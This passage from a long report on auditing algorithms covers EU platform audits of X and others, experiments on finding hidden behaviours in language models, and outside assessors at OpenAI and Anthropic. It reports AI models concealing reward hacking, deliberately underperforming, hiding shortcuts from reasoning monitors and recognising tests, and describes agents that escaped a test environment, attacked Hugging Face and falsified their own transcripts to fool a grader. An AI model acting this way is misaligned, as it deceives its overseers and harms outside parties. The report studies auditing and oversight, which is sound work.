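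It also avoids relying on the platform's own explanations, which can be wrong. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

One proposed test for profiling of minors compares two sets of accounts with the same interests, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. The auditor would first build up a history on each account by watching videos on a topic such as gaming or fitness. The auditor would then use each account for up to an hour a day for 20 days and count the advertisements that matched its interests. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults', the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

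Under that rule, a platform could wrongly pass or wrongly fail. Suppose 10% of advertisements would match an account's interests by chance. If, in a large test, 30% of the advertisements shown to adults' accounts matched and 20% of those shown to minors' accounts did, the platform would pass, although minors were seeing twice as many matches as chance would produce. In a very small test, a platform that did not profile minors might show them 2 matching advertisements out of 20 and show adults 6 out of 20. The platform would fail because that difference is not statistically significant.

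A better test would compare the minors' accounts with one another. If those that watch gaming videos see more gaming advertisements than those that watch fitness videos, their viewing is affecting which advertisements they see. The auditor would still have to check that the platform had not matched the advertisements to the video on screen instead of the viewer.

The researchers also acknowledge that auditors have to build separate software for each platform, that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, and that other teams often cannot reproduce the results. Tests with simulated users cannot show whether a company has adequate security or handles complaints properly, so the researchers want them to supplement conventional audits.

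### X and its two auditors

In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X, formerly Twitter, had broken the DSA, including its duties on systemic risk. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, examined whether X met those duties despite the ongoing investigation. Its *Independent Audit* (2024) followed standards for auditing information systems instead of ISAE 3000.

FTI reached negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks. It found no evidence that X had assessed the risks robustly. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but never produced the document. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but limiting their spread. It counted this policy only as a safeguard and did not consider whether leaving the posts up created risks.

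X judged whether its safeguards worked only by the amount of prohibited content that its systems had missed and users had reported. This measure misses harmful posts that nobody reports and harm from posts that X's rules allow. FTI recommended that X assess the risks of each recommender system and measure the accuracy of any it relied on as a safeguard.

In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted some of FTI's recommendations, such as fixing its contact pages and adding a description of its recommender systems to its terms of service. It refused to act on those about systemic risks and its public advertisement database, and wrote "Not applicable" under "alternative measures" for these provisions. X argued that the Commission was investigating the same provisions and might interpret them differently from FTI, so it would wait for the decision.

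X then hired a different auditor, BDO. The DSA allows this, and changing auditors can protect independence, but Albert found that only X and AliExpress, of the 19 companies audited in the first round, had switched by the second. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms whose guidance advises auditors, in many cases, not to give opinions on duties the Commission is investigating. X could therefore expect BDO to give no opinion on the points where FTI had been most critical, but this does not prove that X chose BDO for that reason.

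BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 requirements:

- For 51, the conclusion was positive or positive with comments.
- For 14, no relevant case had come up during the year, so BDO assessed only the design of X's procedures.
- For 10, including the main duties on systemic risk, BDO gave no conclusion because of the Commission's investigation.

BDO still labelled its overall opinion "Negative", although the rule it quotes requires at least one negative conclusion for that label and BDO had none. It said the opinion would have been "positive with comments" if it had been able to test the other ten requirements.

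FTI had also failed X on its protection of minors, because X generally accepted whatever age users gave. X declined to introduce the age checks that FTI wanted until the Commission issued guidance. A year later, BDO did not give X a negative conclusion on the same duty. X may have improved, or BDO may have been less demanding, but the change in the result alone does not show which.

FTI was not always strict. It found that X gave researchers adequate access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite view in its preliminary findings. It also passed X's advertising database, as "positive with comments". BDO had given no conclusion on either, so neither audit reported a breach in these two areas. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over both, and over X's blue checkmarks. X intends to challenge the fine in court, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish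 arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m* (2026).

### Silence during an investigation

BDO was following a common practice. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG left out six for TikTok. The auditors argue the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen, so they cannot be reasonably sure whether the platform complies. BDO adds that it did not know enough about the Commission's reasons or criteria to design suitable tests. Albert suspects auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

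Holznagel doubts that auditors can legally skip duties that are under investigation, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance and makes no exception for such duties. Confidentiality does not justify the omission, since platforms can remove sensitive information from the published report. EY could not blame a lack of cooperation either, since it wrote that Facebook's owner had cooperated fully. Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors had not relied on it.

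The delegated regulation gives the auditors some support, since it requires them to explain why they could not reach a conclusion. But their argument is stronger against positive conclusions than negative ones, because evidence held by an investigator could easily undermine a finding that a platform complies. Such evidence is much less likely to excuse a platform that cannot produce a risk assessment it claims to have made. Even an auditor who gives no conclusion could run tests and publish the results.

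Holznagel also thinks an investigation is itself a reason for doubt, which under EU rules should lead to more testing. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold opinions in this way. Investigations and appeals can take years, so a platform could go through several audits without any opinion on the duties that worry the Commission most.

### Better results in the second round

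Platforms published the second round of audit reports in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 of them. KPMG itself audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in the audit system's reputation.

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
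| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Negative conclusions about recommender systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% of conclusions in the first round, depending on the provision. Auditors still wanted platforms to explain more clearly how much weight their systems gave to different factors. No platform had internal controls good enough for auditors to rely on them alone.

These figures probably reflect some real progress, as companies had another year to write procedures and fix faults. But the percentages in the table leave out withheld opinions. If an auditor reaches 80 positive and 20 negative conclusions, 20% are negative. If the auditor withholds ten of the negative ones the next year and nothing else changes, the share falls to 11%. Auditors withheld opinions in both rounds, so withholding may explain little of the overall improvement, but it did remove FTI's negative conclusions on X's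 systemic risks from the count.

The overall opinions are even less informative. Nineteen of the 23 platforms received a negative opinion, since a single failure is enough for one. The pornography site Stripchat was the only platform with a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of their duties, although BDO had given X a negative opinion for the same reason.

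Results for a single platform can also change sharply from one round to the next. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round but the highest share of them of any platform in the second, although by Albert's count it had kept the same auditor.

### Researchers whom the platform does not hire

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can check platforms without being commissioned by them. They can access data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and reactions. For data that is not public, a national regulator vets the researchers and then sends their request to the platform. The platform may ask to change the request, but it must then offer other data or another means of access.

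These researchers choose their own questions. They could, for example, investigate whether a feed without profiling differs from the normal one, which EY did not report testing at Facebook. But they do not get an auditor's access to staff and premises, and they still rely on the platform to hand over the data.

In September 2024, X noted that regulators had not yet begun to approve researchers for access to non-public data. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules for access requests. For public data, JD Supra's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* concludes from the fine against X that platforms must not stifle access through their terms of service or technical conditions. Auditors had given little warning of such problems. KPMG found that the second round of audits reached no negative conclusions on Article 40, but noted that auditors had done little testing.

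## Experiments on what auditors gain from seeing inside a neural network

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors cannot examine an AI system rigorously if they can only submit inputs and see outputs. Nobody can try every possible input to a modern network, so this testing can reveal faults but not rule them out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditors think of, as with the investigator who had to guess which details in a CV might stand in for gender.

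One of their examples is a chatbot that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only keep comparing its answers to conservative and liberal users. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no probe can do it, the model probably isn't adapting its answers. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. If a probe could recover an applicant's sex from a hiring network's activations, the applicant's sex still might not affect the score.

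Casper and colleagues based their argument on a survey of techniques rather than a comparison of auditors with and without access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives two more reasons for using black-box tests: they work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks for the developer. It does not settle when an audit needs more than black-box access, and several research groups have since tried to find out by experiment.

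### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its training was scored, and then trained to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

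This supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a very small sample, and the comparison does not separate the effect of access to the weights from the effect of access to the training data. If the training data made the difference, that would be a reason to disclose the data, which auditors can read without special tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published another auditing game in December 2025, comparing ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

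People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a software agent as the auditor, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or praising everything written by employees of one AI company. Further training made the models much less likely to admit to the behaviour when asked.

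The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it could make ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
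| Chat, and a helper that chose the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a white-box tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model, but they need more than an ordinary chat window because the auditor must control the format in which the model receives text. A right to "query the system" might not include this control.

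The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the most robust training against admissions, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

Tools for looking inside a model can give an auditing agent a useful clue that it then fails to follow up. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features and gives each a short description. When the agent examined a model that criticised proposed AI laws, features about regulation helped it find the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about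 code and missed the cheating. The honesty tool hindered the agent because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

These results may understate what a good auditor could do, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long surpassed. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes it as an open challenge to make such tools give auditing agents exceptional gains.

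In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran a similar experiment on decisions about individuals. They trained medical language models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for the young, or low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent examined 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias. For the age bias, pushing the activations towards honesty lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a scale of 1 to 5. The value of white-box access thus depended on the fault, which an auditor does not know in advance.

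### Access compared with data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied how much of the model the auditor could see, along with two limits that arguments about access usually leave out: how many queries the auditor could make and how much computing power the auditor had. They measured how well the audit worked with each combination. If two combinations worked equally well, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

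The auditor in these experiments was a probe, a neural network trained on examples with known answers. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score or probabilities behind that answer, and further levels added hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one closest to the output.

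| | Fairness gaps | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Audited models | 1,650 small networks | 1,500 small networks | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per network | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
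| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

For fairness gaps, the measure was mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the estimated and true gaps. If the true gaps in three networks are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the auditor estimates 0.13, 0.16 and 0.32, the errors are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02, and their average is 0.03.

Seeing more of the network reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

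This is expected, because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The same reasoning applies to New York's impact ratios, which compare selection rates, so auditors there would gain far more from complete data on applicants' sex and race than from a vendor's weights. The finding on computing power is less general, because an auditor with plenty of queries can subtract one average from the other without training a probe.

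**Falsified answers.** In the second task, the developer sometimes passed off the network's answer to one input as its answer to another. The measure of detection was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a detector gives three false answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

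When the probe received only the network's yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 (chance level), however many queries or parameters it had. A plausible "yes" looks the same whether or not it belongs to the applicant being checked. On average across all amounts of data and computing power, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per network made little difference.

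That brings the average to only about 0.7, which is far from proof. An auditor with the weights could do much better by rerunning the query, as anyone can with the lender's small network, but the experiment did not include access to weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that would allow such reruns, "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run whatever procedures they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model. Auditors would still need a way to confirm that the model on the server was the one in use.

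The third task was to detect lies in language models' replies to true-or-false statements. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

| Replies available | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

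A small sample with access to one hidden layer thus gave slightly better results than a sample 30 times as large without it. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by sharing a single layer. The AUROC from the text of the replies alone was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, and with Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers. Because models differ, an access rule that suits one may be too generous or too strict for another.

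The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by changing an answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data usually made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which other kinds of lie may not have.

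The difference between an AUROC of 0.98 and one of 0.67 is larger in practice than it looks. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 replies, 100 of which are lies, and accepts that the detector will flag 5% of the honest ones. If the scores follow bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 90 of the lies but also flags 495 honest replies, so only 15% of the replies it flags are lies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.67 flags just as many honest replies but catches only about 15 lies. The first detector could help an auditor decide which replies to examine, but the second would mostly waste the auditor's time.

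The paper's charts also somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve, because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen on the test data. A cleverer method might achieve more with the same resources, though. Still, the three tasks show that Casper and colleagues' claim is too broad as a rule for every audit. It holds for falsified answers and mostly for lies, but hardly at all for fairness gaps, which most laws on automated decisions require auditors to measure.

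### Tracing one decision

A rejected applicant wants to know which facts led to the decision. The most direct white-box method is to calculate the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input.

The lender's network shows how this works. For the refused applicant with three years in the job and two loans, both hidden units were above zero, so the gradients follow from the weights:

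- Years in the job: 1.1 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.28
- Open loans: −1.1 × 1.2 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.03

One loan fewer would have raised the score by 0.87 and one more would have raised it by 0.80, yet an auditor relying on the gradient would conclude that the loans had almost no influence. The gradient is correct for a tiny change, but loans come in whole numbers, and adding or removing one switches off one of the two units.

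Gradients can still do better than the alternatives. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to follow known rules, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. Each rule used one to four of ten named facts. An auditing agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one white-box tool, and then had to predict further decisions.

When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the agent predicted 75.0% of decisions correctly from the examples alone and 79.7% with the best gradient method. Sparse autoencoders and tools that trace circuits (the chains of internal features that lead to an output) gave no reliable benefit. The gradient method was more useful for identifying which facts counted. For rules with four facts, it raised the agent's score for naming the right ones from 34 to 57 out of 100. But even then the agent predicted only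 61% of decisions correctly, when guessing would get about 50%, and four facts is few compared with the 315 variables in Rotterdam's welfare model.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most tools failed. For the best gradient method, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in the importance scores. For the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, it explained 2%, while which fact was being scored explained 47%. The logit lens could therefore show that the model had registered the colour of the car, but not whether the colour had affected the decision.

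In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found the same gap for behaviour that nobody had planted. One model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They collected thousands of such experiments and asked an agent to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but when the researchers checked one tool's output for a causal link between them, it stated one for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

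These failures may not extend to other methods or models. The agent could read activations but not alter them, so the experiment does not cover methods that switch internal features off to test their effects. Results also depend on how researchers build their test models. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most.

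For now, auditors can sometimes use white-box tools to rank the facts that influenced a decision, which helps them choose what to test, but they cannot use these tools to determine the reason for the decision. To test a fact, they change it and run the model again, which requires only black-box access. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 such tests, cost one or two dollars.

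### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text need not match what produced the answer. If such a model rejects a job application, the employer might still offer the text as the explanation that the law requires, because it is easy to read and comes from the system itself.

In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to explain the rule they actually used, and others to confidently describe a different one. An auditor cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is truthful. An agent predicted 81.8% of decisions when it read the truthful explanations and 73.1% when it read the false ones, which was slightly worse than with no explanation.

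A model's written reasoning can still help auditors. In the medical experiment, the agent's success without white-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's reasoning mentioned the planted bias. But the agent tended to miss the biases that models did not mention, and those are where an audit is most needed.

Training can also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a training run whose scoring took the model's written reasoning into account. Words associated with shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the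 start of training to 36.4% by the end.

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run whose scoring ignored the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the apparent improvement. It was a small run that did not contribute to any product, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. They do show that auditors need to know how a developer trained a model before they rely on what it writes, and that information has to come from documentation rather than from access to activations.

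Auditors may also have less text to read in future. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reports safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

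Auditors should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead to test. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a woman is that she had no forklift licence, auditors can add the licence to her application and run it again. If the model still rejects her, the missing licence was not enough to explain the decision.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests with invented inputs are reliable only if the system treats those inputs like real ones. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly in the laboratory than on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that difference, but a language model may learn a similar one in training, because test questions often look different from ordinary use. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

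Suppose a hiring tool built on a language model takes 10 points off for a career break. An auditor adds career breaks to 1,000 invented CVs, but the model recognises 800 of them as tests and takes nothing off those. The auditor will measure an average loss of 2 points and may well dismiss it as unimportant. Testing more CVs will make this estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10.

This is mainly a problem with language models, since the 15 numbers a credit model receives contain little that could distinguish a test from real use. It also has less effect on evidence from past decisions. New York's auditors normally count decisions that a tool has already made about real applicants, which the tool cannot change afterwards. Vadlamani and colleagues propose going further by continuously monitoring systems in use, with statistical limits on how often they may break a rule.

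However, an auditor cannot isolate a cause from records of real decisions. The auditor has to alter a CV and run it again, and an altered CV is more likely to look like a test. It is probably safest to change one detail in applications the tool has already received and submit them through the same channel as other applications.

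## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside assessors have no legal right to examine the newest models of OpenAI or Anthropic, so they need the company's permission. In 2026 both companies gave some assessors far more access than before, but the terms left the companies some control over what the public could read.

The most detailed example followed a July 2026 accident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and reached some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

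### Why OpenAI did not have to report the breach

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The breach did not trigger this duty because the law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage on that scale.

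The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. This provision comes closest to applying, because some agents falsified records of their actions. But they did so in small trials, and the deception targeted an automated grader rather than OpenAI's staff.

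A reportable incident would not have brought in outside investigators either, because SB 53 gives them no right of access. It also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Alabama's attorney general has since sent OpenAI a subpoena, which can compel the company to produce documents but does not require anyone to publish them.

### Six days on site

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

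The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercises had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period, from June 26 to July 13. It said that on June 26 a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later used as a message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigators' records supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit.

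The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under changed conditions. They could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but could not find out whether it would have stayed out if its exercise had been solvable.

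OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It cited intellectual property in allowing only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators' private report had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators state in the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

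METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

### Testing whether the records were complete

The investigators originally had two days. During that first visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and an auditor who receives a sample chosen by the company cannot tell what is missing from it.

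The investigators used a copy of the messages that agents had left for one another to check how much of the activity the transcripts covered. On a second visit, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

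OpenAI had earlier decided against supplying a fuller set of transcripts because collecting it would take too long. It then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to a likely author and concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

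The investigators learned only during the extra visit that agents had falsified their own transcripts, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI was entitled to hold them to the original two days, and if it had, their report would have missed the falsification.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they noticed only later. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and another time it did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with a harmless description. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Using a rival company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but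 OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its confidential records to a competitor.

### What the investigators could and could not examine

OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference in early August. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader, which the agents wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers to the exercises. The media had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. Hiding the answers more carefully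 would therefore not have removed the motive. The finding about motive rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, which can mislead, but their messages and actions are consistent with it.

The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. For these matters the public depends on a report that OpenAI published the same day, August 26, which the investigators had not seen beforehand.

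OpenAI's report is unflattering. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff decided the test did not need to stop. Agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, and OpenAI found that its training might have rewarded similar behaviour. The June alarm fell within the investigators' period, but their seven questions did not cover how staff had responded. The outside checks on this part of the incident came from the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers, whom OpenAI had engaged to validate key findings.

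That gap has since narrowed somewhat. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### How independent the investigation was

METR calls the investigation an excellent precedent and praises OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it first planned. Some critics blame OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal authority to investigate American air accidents and whose questions and reports airlines cannot choose or cut.

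The investigators' own account partly supports the critics. They knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admit that this influenced their judgment during drafting and redaction. After OpenAI commented on several drafts, they corrected errors and also changed the report's emphasis and tone. They say they stand by their conclusions, which is believable because the conclusions were embarrassing for OpenAI. But readers cannot tell how the emphasis would have differed without OpenAI's comments.

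METR's need for access to the companies probably puts more pressure on it than money does. It charged no fee, and in August it reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. But its list of updates for 2026 includes eight reviews or tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and systems, all of which required the companies' cooperation. METR therefore has a reason to be lenient, much like the accounting firms that audit social media platforms.

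### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

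METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls within them. The company says some information about its safety work could help malicious users, and other details, such as its computing power and training methods, are commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the full evidence and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

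These terms improve on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older arrangement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at these companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

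Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism, since Anthropic can no longer simply suppress an unwelcome report. But Anthropic could still decide not to continue with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

In its first major report from inside Anthropic, METR assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

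METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They state that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

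That reason is hard to dismiss, because a description of what makes research faster could help a competitor. But redacting it serves Anthropic's commercial interests as well as public safety, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were necessary for either. METR also describes a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the power described in the October announcement. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

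The published evidence does not settle the question. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of the unpublished evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

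METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions to treat with caution.

Access also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

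### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

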